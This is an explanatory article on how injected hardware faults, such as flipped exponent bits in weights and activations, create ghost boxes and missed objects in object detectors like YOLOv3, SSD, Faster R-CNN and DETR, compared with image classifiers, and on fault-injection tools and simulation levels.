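# How injected hardware faults change the output of object detectors, and how that differs from image classifiers

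## What detectors and classifiers output, and what a hardware fault is

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns one label to a whole picture. An object detector is a neural network that returns a list of objects, each with a rectangular box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Vehicles and robots mostly need detectors because they have to steer around objects, and a label doesn't give an object's position. Both kinds of network run on chips, often graphics processors (GPUs), which occasionally corrupt a number they store or compute. The physical cause of such a corruption is called a hardware fault. Engineers study the effects of faults through fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a value, a circuit or an input, run the network, and compare the output with that of a fault-free run of the same network on the same input.

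That comparison is easy for a classifier, since the label either changed or did not. In a detector's list of boxes, a fault may alter some boxes and leave the others intact (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022, *Hardware faults that matter*). Judging a partly damaged list requires knowing how the network produces it.

### One street picture, two networks

Darknet-53, described in *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), is a typical image classifier, trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It is a convolutional network. Each layer slides small grids of learned numbers, called weights, over the previous layer's output and computes how well the pattern at each position matches them. The results are intermediate values, also called neurons or activations, and a grid of them is a feature map. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the last convolutional layer produces 1,024 feature maps of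 8 by 8 cells. The network averages each map to a single number, computes 1,000 scores from these averages, and applies a softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. The category with the highest number becomes the label. For a photograph of a street with a pedestrian, a cyclist and a parked van, the label might be "minivan", which leaves out the pedestrian and the cyclist.

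A detector usually begins with the same kind of layers as a classifier. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, which takes an existing classification network, removes its classification layers and adds convolutional layers of decreasing size. It places four or six default boxes of preset shapes at every cell of six feature maps, which makes 8,732 candidate boxes for a picture of 300 by 300 pixels. For each box, the network computes four numbers that shift and stretch it, plus a score for every class and one for "background". With the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, an older detection benchmark, that comes to 25 numbers per box, or about 218,000 per picture, compared with 1,000 for Darknet-53.

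Nearly all of these boxes cover road, wall or sky. Liu and colleagues remove most of them with a confidence threshold, discarding every box that scores below 0.01. Many near-copies remain, because SSD's training allows several neighbouring boxes to score highly for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these. It keeps the most confident box of a class, deletes all boxes of that class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the most confident box left until it has processed every box. Liu and colleagues then keep the 200 best detections of the image. If all goes well, the output for the street picture is three boxes with high scores and others with low scores.

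The score threshold determines how many of these low-scoring detections appear in the output. The pipeline Liu and colleagues describe uses a threshold of 0.01, but the sample pictures in their paper show only detections with scores above 0.6. The pipeline would therefore keep a corrupted box with a score of 0.3, though it would be missing from pictures drawn that way. The number of errors reported in a fault-injection experiment thus depends on the threshold the experimenters chose.

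### Three families of detectors

SSD is a one-stage detector: it predicts classes and boxes in a single pass, densely over its feature maps. So do the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") models and RetinaNet, whose particular contribution is a training rule that keeps the mass of background boxes from outweighing the few real objects. YOLOv3, which many fault-injection studies use, builds on the layers of Darknet-53 and predicts three boxes per cell at three scales. *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) counts 120,960 of them for an image of 1,024 by 1,920 pixels. Each box carries four coordinates, an "objectness" score for whether anything is there at all, and one score per class. Redmon and Farhadi dropped the softmax here and let each class score stand alone, so that one box can be both "woman" and "person". The width of a box is

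b_w = p_w · e^(t_w),

where p_w is the width of the preset box and t_w the raw output of the network. A raw output of 0 leaves the width as it is, 1 multiplies it by 2.7, and 5 multiplies it by 148.

Two-stage detectors first find regions that may contain objects, then classify them. The standard example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). A small network inside it, the region proposal network, scores roughly 20,000 preset boxes on an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. The scores reflect only whether a box contains an object, not which kind. NMS cuts these boxes to about 2,000 proposals, and the detector uses at most the best 300 when it runs on new images. The remaining layers use the features under each proposal to assign a class and adjust the box. Another round of NMS then removes duplicate detections.

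Transformer-based detectors start from DETR, the "detection transformer", which *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced. A transformer is a network built on attention, an operation in which every element of a set draws information from every other element. DETR feeds convolutional features into a transformer together with a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, and each query produces exactly one prediction: a box with a class, or "no object". The number of queries has to exceed the number of objects a picture is likely to contain. On COCO, the usual benchmark of everyday photographs, images hold 7 labelled objects on average and at most 63 in the training set, and DETR makes 100 predictions, as the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) also reports. During training, an algorithm pairs every real object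 with only one prediction, and the loss pushes all other predictions towards "no object", so a second box on the same pedestrian counts as an error. DETR thereby learns to avoid duplicates and needs no NMS. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) injected faults into two of DETR's descendants, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR.

| Detector | Family | Candidates for one image | NMS |
|---|---|---|---|
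| SSD | one-stage | 8,732 (300 × 300 pixels) | yes |
| YOLOv3 | one-stage | 120,960 (1,024 × 1,920 pixels) | yes |
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | about 20,000, then up to 300 proposals (1,000 × 600 pixels) | yes, on proposals and on final boxes |
| DETR | transformer-based | 100 | no |

Unlike transformers, convolutional detectors generally needed NMS until YOLOv10 (2024) added a second output branch trained to give one box per object. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developer's own account of a recent YOLO model, describes the same approach but notes that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS. YOLO26 also keeps an optional dense branch for users who put accuracy first, and the overlapping boxes from that branch still need suppression. Anyone who analyses a deployed YOLO26 therefore has to check which branch the exported version runs.

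### When a box counts as correct

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. It is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes.

Suppose the pedestrian in the street picture fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, an area of 4,000. The fault-free run produces a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. At the usual threshold of 0.5, and with the right class, this is a true positive. Now a fault pushes the box another 10 pixels to the right. The shared area falls to 2,000, the combined area grows to 6,000, and the IoU drops to 0.33. The box no longer matches the pedestrian, which produces two errors. The pedestrian becomes a missed object (a false negative, meaning a real object with no matching detection), and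 the box becomes a false positive, which is also a ghost detection because the fault caused it. Qutub and colleagues count such cases this way. A "car" on an empty stretch of road would also be a ghost detection, and if the cyclist's box vanished, the cyclist would be a missed object.

The fault-free run is necessary here because detectors make mistakes even on healthy hardware. If a network puts a "person" box on an advertising poster in both runs, the box is a false positive in both but not a ghost detection in either.

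The 0.5 threshold is a rather coarse convention. Redmon and Farhadi cite an experiment in which people found it surprisingly hard to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye. A pedestrian counted as missed in a results table may therefore have a box that a human observer would have accepted. Average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, and IVMOD, which Qutub and colleagues designed for fault injection, are both calculated from these matches, so they depend on the threshold too.

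### Where faults come from

Neutrons are the best-studied cause. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) put GPUs into neutron beams to measure how often they fail. Their paper, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, reports that about 13 neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour at sea level. A neutron that strikes a transistor can disturb its state. In a memory cell, this flips a stored bit. In a logic circuit, it produces a brief current spike, which causes an error only if a storage element captures it. Engineers call these soft errors because the device is usually undamaged.

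Chips can also develop faults without outside interference. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues list ageing and variations in manufacturing, temperature and voltage as causes. Papers classify these causes differently. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of a data-centre GPU by Duke University and NVIDIA, treats wear-out and manufacturing variation as sources of lasting defects. Syed and colleagues, however, include ageing, manufacturing variation and heat among the causes of soft errors. Both can be right, since a weak transistor may produce occasional errors before it fails permanently. An analyst can therefore infer little about how long a fault will last from its cause.

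How long a fault lasts matters a lot for a vehicle that processes many images a second. A transient fault is brief. Qutub and colleagues model it as a random bit flip that affects the inference on one image (one pass of the network) and then disappears. A permanent fault stays, and they model it as a bit stuck at 0 or 1 across many images, regardless of the value the network writes there. A stuck bit has no effect when the correct value matches it, so even a permanent fault can have intermittent effects.

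Faults also differ in which number they corrupt. A neuron fault corrupts an intermediate value, which exists only while the network processes the current image, whereas a weight fault corrupts a stored parameter. A convolutional layer uses each weight at every position of the feature map, so a single wrong weight in the first layer of Darknet-53 is used at 65,536 positions. On real hardware, a flipped weight would stay in memory until something reloads it. A "transient weight fault", where experimenters restore the weight after each image, is a modelling choice that represents a system that reloads its weights for each image.

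Many memories have an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits stored with the data that let the hardware correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two. Syed and colleagues point out that the multiply-accumulate units of accelerators, the circuits that do a neural network's arithmetic, have no such protection. Qutub and colleagues assume that a hardware fault will appear as a wrong neuron value or a wrong weight, and they inject it there without modeling the circuits.

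### What can follow from a fault

Many faults are masked, meaning the output is the same as in a fault-free run. This happens when the network never uses the corrupted value or later steps cancel the error. If the program finishes normally but its output is wrong and nothing signals an error, the result is a silent data corruption (SDC). If the error is detected but the system cannot correct it, the result is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE).

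A wrong number in a neural network's last layer doesn't always change the label or detections, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues divide SDCs into two kinds. An SDC is tolerable if it changes the numbers but not the label or detections, and critical if it changes the label or detections, wholly or in part. For example, an SDC that lowers the confidence of a pedestrian detection from 0.92 to 0.90 is tolerable, but one that makes the detector miss the pedestrian is critical.

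Papers use the term DUE for different events. For Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, a DUE is a crash or a program that stops responding. Tung and colleagues use the term only for errors that the hardware itself reports, and count hangs separately. Qutub and colleagues, who work in software and do not crash chips, use it for computations that produce an infinite value or a NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero). They reason that a program can easily check for these values. Tung and colleagues count the same values as silent corruption, because the GPU outputs them without reporting an error. In their simulation, NaN and infinity made up only 1.01% of the corrupted values, so a check for them would have caught little. But these figures come from permanent faults and small arithmetic test programs, and may not apply to a bit flip inside a detector.

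### The 32 bits of a number

How far a flipped bit moves a value depends on where in the number it sits. Most of the injection studies on detectors use FP32, the standard 32-bit floating-point format. Bit 31 holds the sign. Bits 30 to 23 hold the exponent E, a whole number between 0 and 255. Bits 22 to 0 hold the mantissa M, which supplies the digits. For all ordinary numbers (E from 1 to 254) the value is

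(−1)^sign × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M / 2^23).

An exponent field of 255 represents infinity or NaN, and an exponent field of 0 represents zero and extremely small numbers. The number 0.75 is 1.5 × 2^(−1), so its exponent field holds 126. Flipping one of its bits gives the following.

| Flipped bit | Field | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | sign | −0.75 |
| 30 | exponent, highest bit | about 2.6 × 10^38 |
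| 29 | exponent, second-highest bit | about 4.1 × 10^(−20) |
| 23 | exponent, lowest bit | 1.5 |
| 22 | mantissa, highest bit | 0.5 |
| 0 | mantissa, lowest bit | 0.75000006 |

Bit 30 is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude. Flipping it multiplies a number below 1 by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and turns a number from 1 up to 2 into infinity or NaN. In numbers of 2 and above, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks any value of ordinary size to practically zero. Flips in the mantissa are harmless by comparison. Qutub and colleagues saw no relevant effect from them on detectors, and Syed and colleagues count faulty detections only for flips in the nine sign and exponent bits. The shorter format BF16 also has eight exponent bits, so it has the same weakness. FP16 has five, and its largest finite value is 65,504, so a flip cannot produce finite values nearly as large.

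## How the same fault acts on a label and on a list of boxes

Flipping bit 30, the highest exponent bit of an FP32 number, turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38, 1.0 into infinity and 2.0 into 0. Weights and activations tend to have different sizes, so the same flip harms them differently.

### Where the huge numbers come from

Trained weights are small. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) reports that only two weights in four well-known image classifiers lie outside the range from −2 to 2. Most are far below 1, where flipping bit 30 produces a huge but finite number, turning 0.02 into 6.8 × 10^36, for example. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), points out that a single flip cannot turn a number below 1 into infinity or NaN, because those require all eight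 exponent bits to be 1 and such a number has at least two at 0. The next few exponent bits of a typical weight are already 1, and flipping one of those only shrinks the weight. In the same paper's tests on the classifier ResNet-50, bit 30 accounted for 99.8% of the wrong labels that weight faults caused.

This holds only for single bit flips. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) describes attacks that use electromagnetic pulses to corrupt stored weights. These attacks can set a whole byte at once, and about 1.3% of the FP32 weights in an attacked block became NaN.

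Activations vary more than weights. Geissler and colleagues recorded fault-free maxima between 1 and 45 in ResNet-50, depending on the layer, and up to 360 in the classifier VGG-16. A single bit flip can turn an activation between 1 and 2 into infinity or NaN; it can't do this to an activation of 3, but flipping bit 29 of that activation gives 5.5 × 10^19. This fits what Qutub and colleagues saw in detectors, where neuron faults produced ghosts through any of the three highest exponent bits, while weight faults produced them almost only through bit 30.

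A corrupted weight acts at every position of the feature map, and later layers usually make the resulting peaks grow. A sum that passes 3.4 × 10^38 becomes infinity, and adding infinities of opposite sign gives NaN. Many networks apply an activation function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0, so a hugely negative value disappears there, along with whatever the feature map had encoded at that position. YOLOv3 uses a "leaky" version that multiplies negative numbers by 0.1, according to the settings listed in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors* (Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, 2022). A value of −10^36 would therefore continue through the network as −10^35, which is no less destructive.

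### Adding the same amount to every score

If a fault adds the same amount c to every class score of a classifier, the same class still has the highest score, so the label does not change. The softmax percentages do not change either, because every term is multiplied by e^c, which cancels in the division.

YOLOv3 does not compare its candidates with each other at this point. It converts the raw objectness score t of each one into a confidence with the logistic function,

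σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

and a fixed threshold decides which candidates survive. For a picture of 416 by 416 pixels, the network predicts three boxes per cell on grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells, or 10,647 candidates. The table shows what a shift of 6 in either direction does to three of them. The raw scores are invented for illustration, and the rest is a derivation from the logistic function.

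| Candidate | Raw score | Confidence | After +6 | After −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 3 | 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.047 |
| Road, weak background | −4 | 0.018 | 0.88 | 0.00005 |
| Sky, strong background | −10 | 0.00005 | 0.018 | 0.0000001 |

Neither shift would have changed a classifier's label. In the detector, with a threshold of 0.5, the upward shift produces a ghost object on the patch of road but none in the sky. The number of ghosts in the image depends on how many of the 10,647 raw scores were above −6 before the fault. The downward shift makes the detector miss the pedestrian.

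An exponent flip can shift scores by far more than 6. A shift of 10^30 gives every candidate it reaches a confidence of 1, or of 0 if the shift is negative. Qutub and colleagues found ghosts with very high confidence. In images that neuron faults had corrupted, the average confidence of YOLOv3's detections on COCO rose from 0.52 to 0.99.

YOLOv3's training gives it little besides objectness to suppress such ghosts. Redmon and Farhadi explain that a candidate that belongs to no object is penalized only for its objectness, not for its class scores or coordinates. Training therefore does not push a box on empty road towards a low "car" score or a sensible shape. Implementations commonly multiply objectness by the class score before applying the threshold. For a road candidate with a "car" score of 0.7, the upward shift would raise this product from 0.013 to 0.62.

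The argument changes for SSD, which has no separate objectness score. SSD applies a softmax to each box's scores, including one for "background", so adding the same amount to every score has no effect, just as in a classifier. A class's confidence depends on the gap between its score and the background score. For example, a box with a background score of 6, a "car" score of 1 and negligible scores for everything else has a "car" confidence of 0.007. If a fault adds 6 to the "car" score alone, the confidence rises to 0.73, and the same fault can do this at many positions.

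### How one fault reaches many scores

An exactly equal shift is an idealisation, but YOLOv3's last layer comes close to it because it applies the same weights at every cell. At each scale, this layer produces 255 feature maps, 85 for each of the three preset boxes. One of those 85 maps holds the box's objectness score at every cell, so on the finest grid a single corrupted weight behind that map can change 2,704 objectness scores, a quarter of the total. The change at each cell is the error in the weight times the activation there, so it varies in size but has the same sign wherever the activations do.

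In a classifier, each weight in the last layer feeds only one class score, so corrupting it shifts that score alone, which can change the label. A fault in an earlier layer shifts all the class scores, but by different amounts, because each class has its own weights for the features. The part of the shift that is the same for every class doesn't affect the label, but the rest can.

Darknet-53 also has some protection against local errors because it averages its final feature maps. An error of 16 in one of a map's 64 cells moves the average by only 0.25. YOLOv3 doesn't average, so the full error goes into the candidates around that cell. Averaging makes little difference for an error of 10^36, since a sixty-fourth of it is still far larger than every other value.

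But many faults cause only small errors in an operation's output. Bolchini and colleagues flipped single bits in the registers of a GPU while it ran individual operations of YOLOv3. Of 360,000 flips, 137,004 changed the operation's output, and for most types of operation at least 70% of the errors were no larger than 1. In the three convolutions they tested, 41% to 51% of the corrupted outputs had only one wrong value. Another 21% to 33% had errors at the same location in several feature maps, and 12% to 19% had errors along a row.

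Whether an error of 1 in the last layer matters depends on the confidence threshold. With the logistic function, raising a raw score from −4 to −3 raises the confidence from 0.018 to 0.047, still far below a threshold of 0.5. With SSD's threshold of 0.01, the same error would let some boxes through, such as one whose score rises from −5 (a confidence of 0.0067) to −4 (0.018).

### Boxes of the wrong size

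Classifiers don't output boxes, so only detectors can make coordinate errors. YOLOv3 sets a box's width and height by multiplying those of a preset box, called an anchor, by the exponentials of the raw outputs t_w and t_h. One anchor is 30 pixels wide and 61 tall, a plausible shape for a pedestrian. If a fault adds 2 to t_w for a box of that size, the width grows by a factor of 7.4 to 222 pixels, more than half the width of a 416-pixel image. If it also adds 2 to t_h, the box becomes 451 pixels tall, too tall for the image. Subtracting 2 from t_w instead shrinks the width to 4 pixels.

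In FP32, e^t overflows to infinity when t exceeds about 89 and rounds to 0 below about −104, so a large enough error in t_w gives a box of infinite or zero width. Qutub and colleagues, who clip boxes to the edges of the image, found boxes of zero width or height in their corrupted outputs, and others that filled the entire image.

A fault in the coordinates can enlarge a box without limit, but it cannot move the centre out of its grid cell, because YOLOv3 passes the centre coordinates through the logistic function. The cells are only 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide at this resolution, so ghosts far from any object must come from candidates already at those locations.

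A small error in the coordinates can spoil a correct box. Adding 0.69 to t_w doubles the width, which lowers the IoU with the original box to 0.5 if the centre stays fixed. If both width and height change, adding 0.35 to each of t_w and t_h is enough. Bolchini and colleagues saw errors of this modest size most often, but the errors would have to occur in the coordinates themselves to have this effect. The detector would then miss the object and report a ghost, even if the class and confidence were right.

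### How ghosts hide real objects

A fault can also make a detector miss an object whose own box is intact. If the fault creates a false box that overlaps the correct one and has a higher confidence score, non-maximum suppression (NMS) may delete the correct box.

Suppose a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide, and the detector's box for it has the right size but sits 5 pixels too far to the right. Its IoU with the pedestrian is 0.78, which is a good match. A fault then raises the confidence of another candidate box to 0.99, above the correct box's 0.92. This candidate has the same size and class but sits 18 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.51, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the candidate and deletes the correct box. The candidate's IoU with the pedestrian is only 0.38, too low to count as a match. The output therefore has one false detection, or ghost, and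 one missed pedestrian, although the fault did not change the correct box.

A ghost can suppress a correct box only if the two overlap heavily and share a class. A ghost that fills a 416-pixel picture has an IoU of about 0.01 with a 30 × 61 box and won't suppress it. A "car" ghost won't suppress a pedestrian box either, because NMS treats each class separately. The ghosts that can displace a correct box are the near-copies around a real object that NMS normally removes. A large upward shift in the raw scores also erases the ranking among these boxes, because the logistic function in FP32 rounds to exactly 1 above a raw score of about 17. The good box and its poor neighbours then tie, and which one survives depends on the sorting routine.

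The limit on the number of detections, 200 in SSD and 1,000 in the tests by Qutub and colleagues, can also remove correct boxes. If enough ghosts with confidences above 0.92 survive NMS, they fill the list and the pedestrian's box is dropped, even if no ghost is near it. An analyst who finds an object missing among many ghosts should therefore check the candidates before NMS and before the limit is applied. If the correct box is still there, the fault did not damage the evidence for the object, and the loss happened in post-processing.

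### Two-stage and transformer detectors

Faster R-CNN ranks its proposals and passes at most the best 300 to the second stage, however high or low their scores are. Each of these then goes through a separate classification, where it must beat "background". Adding the same amount to every score in the first stage leaves the ranking unchanged, as it would in a classifier, unless the scores saturate. But a fault that scrambles the ranking can push the pedestrian's proposals out of the best 300, and the remaining layers cannot recover them.

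If this reasoning is right, faults should cause missed objects but few ghosts. Qutub and colleagues found that, on average, their faults added no ghosts to Faster R-CNN's output but erased some of its correct detections. The explanation is still an inference, because they did not trace the errors through the two stages. They also injected faults only into convolutional layers, saying that the fully connected layers had made little difference to their data. A fault in the final class scores could still, in principle, produce ghosts. If it raised the "car" score of every proposal, up to 300 car detections would enter the last round of NMS.

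DETR makes 100 predictions, so it cannot produce more than 100 ghosts, and because it doesn't use NMS, a ghost can't delete the correct box next to it. Its weak point is attention, which lets one wrong value reach every prediction. In an attention layer, each object query computes a score for every element of the image features, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the elements' values. If 100 elements have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.01. A fault that adds 20 to one score gives that element almost all the weight, so the other elements contribute almost nothing, but the result stays within the normal range. A corrupted value is worse because if one element's value becomes 10^36, even a weight of 0.01 adds 10^34 to the result of every query that uses it.

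Syed and colleagues show that a single flipped bit in a self-attention layer of DINO-DETR can create ghost objects, and they report that such errors can also erase detections. DINO-DETR uses deformable attention, where each query collects features from a few positions that the network computes for it. A fault in that computation would presumably make the query collect features from the wrong part of the image and miss its object. Syed and colleagues found the attention layers of these detectors more resilient than the convolutional layers of YOLOv3 and SSD, so the wide reach of attention does not seem to make the detectors more fragile overall.

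### Where the contrast ends

An exponent flip can also change a classifier's label if it raises one score more than the others. If "minivan" has a score of 9 and "bicycle" a score of 4, adding 6 to "bicycle" changes the label. Geissler and colleagues show such a failure in LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, which classified a "0" as a "7" after they put a large value into one weight of its first layer. In their tests of ResNet-50, a single weight fault turned a correct label into a wrong one 1.8% of the time, and a neuron fault did so 1.3% of the time. When a weight fault pushed an activation outside its normal range, the label was wrong in 98% of cases. VGG-16 and the older classifier AlexNet more often kept the right label when a neuron fault pushed an activation out of range.

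The sources disagree on whether detectors fail more often. Saxena (2021), in the NVIDIA slides *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, states that unprotected detection networks have a high rate of silent data corruption, "unlike classification networks", but gives no figures for classifiers. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) covers three detectors and two classifiers and puts the typical rate for hardware faults at about 1% to 3%, without separating the two groups. That is roughly the rate expected if bit 30 caused nearly all the errors, since a random flip hits it once in 32 tries. The second source is better evidence because it states what it counted: a changed label for classifiers, and additional false positives or missed objects for detectors. On that evidence, detectors and classifiers differ more in how much of the output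 a fault can change than in how often a fault changes it.

Most bit flips don't visibly change either a classifier's label or a detector's list of boxes. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected single-bit flips into YOLOv3, only 2.9% of them affected the output in FP32, compared with 9.3% in FP16. Part of the difference is probably because a 16-bit number has fewer unimportant bits for a random flip to land on.

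Weights stored as 8-bit integers (INT8) have no exponent, and *The Weight of a Bit* notes that the format limits how large a corrupted weight can get. A bit flip can still create a ghost. Suppose the integers from −127 to 127 represent weights from −1 to 1. A weight of −0.024 is stored as −3, and flipping its top bit gives 125, or 0.98, a change of about 1. If that weight feeds an objectness score in YOLOv3's last layer and the activation at some cell is 6, the score there rises by about 6, the same shift that turned the patch of road into a ghost.

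## Choosing which faults to inject, and at what level

The examples so far put the fault directly into a weight, an activation or a score, but on a real chip a fault starts in a transistor. By the time it reaches the network's numbers, it may have changed one value, a row of values or a large part of a feature map. Anyone planning a series of injections, called a campaign, has to choose where to inject the faults, from the circuit up to the network's numbers. Corrupting the numbers is fast, but the experimenter has to guess which ones the hardware would have corrupted, and how. Injecting faults into the circuit removes most of this guesswork, but computing the effect of a single fault can then take hours.

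| Level, from cheapest to most realistic | What the experimenter corrupts | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tensors in software | a weight, or a value in a layer's output | the arithmetic inside the layer, and the chip |
| Instructions on a real GPU | the result of one machine instruction | schedulers, pipeline registers and other parts hidden from programs |
| Register-transfer or gate-level simulation | any storage element or wire of a simulated chip | whole detectors on a GPU, because the simulation is too slow |
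| Neutron beam | the whole chip at once | the place where the fault began, and its path to the output |

### Corrupting tensors in software

A detector written in PyTorch, a Python framework for neural networks, passes feature maps from layer to layer as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. The injection tool PyTorchFI attaches a function called a hook to a layer. PyTorch calls the hook as soon as the layer has computed its output, and the hook overwrites one or more values before the next layer receives the tensor. Weights exist before the run, so the tool can change them in advance without a hook.

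PyTorchALFI extends PyTorchFI to large campaigns. Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, describe the tool, which also produced the detector results of Qutub and colleagues. A campaign with it goes like this:

1. The experimenter loads a trained detector and a dataset, and writes a scenario file. It states whether the faults go into neurons or weights (one run cannot mix them), which layers they may hit, and whether a fault replaces a number with a random one or flips a bit. It also gives the range of bits. The range 0 to 31 covers a whole FP32 number.
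2. The experimenter sets how many faults each image gets and how long a fault stays: for one image (a transient fault), for a batch of images, or for a full pass through the dataset, which can represent a permanent fault.
3. The tool draws all the faults before the first inference. With one new fault per image, 5,000 images and two passes need 10,000 faults. It saves them as a matrix with one column per fault. For a neuron fault, the column holds the image's place in its batch, the layer, the channel, the position in the feature map and the bit.
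4. The tool runs the fault-free and the corrupted detector on the same images. It can also run a third version that contains a protection, with the same faults. Monitors record any NaN or infinite values.
5. The tool saves the scenario, the faults with each number's value before and after the flip, and the boxes, classes and scores from every version of the detector.
6. The experimenter compares the lists of boxes and computes average precision or IVMOD.

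The fault matrix is saved as a file, so another laboratory can repeat a campaign exactly, down to the faulty bit that made the detector miss a pedestrian in a particular image.

A setting in the scenario file determines whether the tool chooses layers with equal probability or in proportion to their size. YOLOv3's first layer has 864 weights and its largest layers have about 4.7 million each, so with equal probability the tool would pick any given weight in the first layer about 5,500 times as often as one in a largest layer. In a memory chip, every stored weight takes up the same space and is about equally likely to be hit by a fault, so a campaign meant to represent memory faults should choose layers in proportion to their size.

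The choice of bits matters as much. Gräfe and colleagues report that a single weight fault made the classifier VGG-16 fail in 11.8% of inferences, but they flipped only exponent bits, so this rate needs rescaling before comparison with a campaign over all 32 bits. Even at the same bit position, the damage depends on the original value. *TreeFI* (2026), tested on classifiers, uses this dependence to choose its faults and needs up to 72.1 times fewer injections than a conventional campaign.

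PyTorchALFI supports two- and three-dimensional convolutions and fully connected layers, and users can add other trainable layers. NMS and the softmax inside a transformer's attention are not trainable layers, so a standard campaign injects no faults into them. The more basic limitation is that the hook changes a value only after it has been computed. Gräfe and colleagues say that such a change can represent a fault in the circuit that did the multiplication or in the register that holds the result. A flipped bit describes a damaged register well, but using it to represent a fault in the multiplication circuit is an assumption that the tool cannot check.

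### Corrupting instructions on a real GPU

NVBitFI, an injection tool from NVIDIA, works one level lower, on the machine instructions that a GPU executes to run a detector, such as "multiply these two numbers and add a third". It lists the executed instructions, picks one at random, changes the value that instruction writes and lets the program continue on the real chip. It needs no source code, so it can also inject errors into the closed NVIDIA libraries that do most of a detector's arithmetic. An error can therefore corrupt a half-finished sum inside a convolution. It can also corrupt a memory address and crash the program, which rarely happens when a hook changes a feature map.

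Newer systems may need a tool other than NVBitFI. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that NVBitFI's core library supports NVIDIA drivers only up to the 575 series and that its injection mode failed on a 580 driver. The team wrote its own injector with NVBit, the library NVBitFI is built on, and inspected the machine code to confirm that the injector corrupted the intended register. For intermittent faults, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also built on NVBit, because existing tools mainly offered single transient faults and permanent register faults.

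NVBitFI can corrupt only what a program can address. It cannot directly corrupt the GPU's schedulers, which control when calculations run, or its caches, which hold data on its way to the arithmetic units. Faults there can have effects that changing a single result cannot reproduce. In *GPU Reliability Assessment*, Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues measured how much the level of injection matters. They tested 11 general GPU programs, none of them an object detector, with both NVBitFI and a simulator that models the GPU's registers, shared memory and caches cycle by cycle. For 23 of the 55 possible pairs of programs (42%), the two methods disagreed about which program was more vulnerable. The simulations took 1,258 machine days, compared with 10 for the NVBitFI experiments.

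If the same holds for detectors, an engineer who compares two of them with NVBitFI might choose the more fragile one. But Yang and colleagues simulated faults in memories without an error-correcting code (ECC). ECC would repair most of these faults, so their result matters mainly for chips with unprotected memories. On a chip with ECC, the dangerous faults are in the logic, and studying them requires a model of the logic.

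### Simulating the logic of the chip

Before manufacturing a chip, engineers describe it at the register-transfer level (RTL), listing every register and the operations that move values between registers. A gate-level description is more detailed and lists the individual logic gates. In a simulation of either, an experimenter can flip any signal or hold it at a fixed value and trace the effects.

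Simulating faults in complete applications at the register-transfer level takes too long. In *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*, Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021) estimate that simulating one fault in an application such as YOLOv3 would take more than 10 hours on their 12-processor server. The 48,000 faults their study needed would take about 54 years. They instead simulated only 12 common instructions and a small matrix multiplication at this level, injected more than 1.5 million faults, and recorded how each one changed the results. They then used a modified NVBitFI to apply the recorded changes to complete programs on a real GPU, which took 350 GPU hours.

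An NVIDIA GPU runs threads in warps, groups of 32 that perform the same instruction on different data. In the simulation, a fault in an ordinary arithmetic unit corrupted one thread. A fault in the scheduler corrupted 28 of the 32 on average, and one in the pipeline registers, which hold values between processing steps, corrupted 18. In the matrix multiplication, at least 70% of the silent corruptions from scheduler faults affected more than one element of the result.

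These wider errors have more effect on the final output. When the researchers corrupted one thread at a time in YOLOv3, single-bit flips changed the output in 17% of cases and the recorded errors did so in 27%. They also corrupted whole tiles, blocks of 8 by 8 values, using the patterns from the simulation, which caused critical errors in 15% of cases for YOLOv3 and 20% for the digit classifier LeNet. No single-bit flip or single-thread error had changed a label in LeNet. Tile errors may have had more effect because LeNet's layers are so small that a tile is a considerable part of one.

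The simulated GPU was a copy of the G80, a much older NVIDIA design, because no open RTL model of a newer one was available. The paper argues that modern GPUs still contain schedulers and pipeline registers of the same kind, but it did not test tensor cores, the matrix units that do much of the neural-network arithmetic in recent GPUs.

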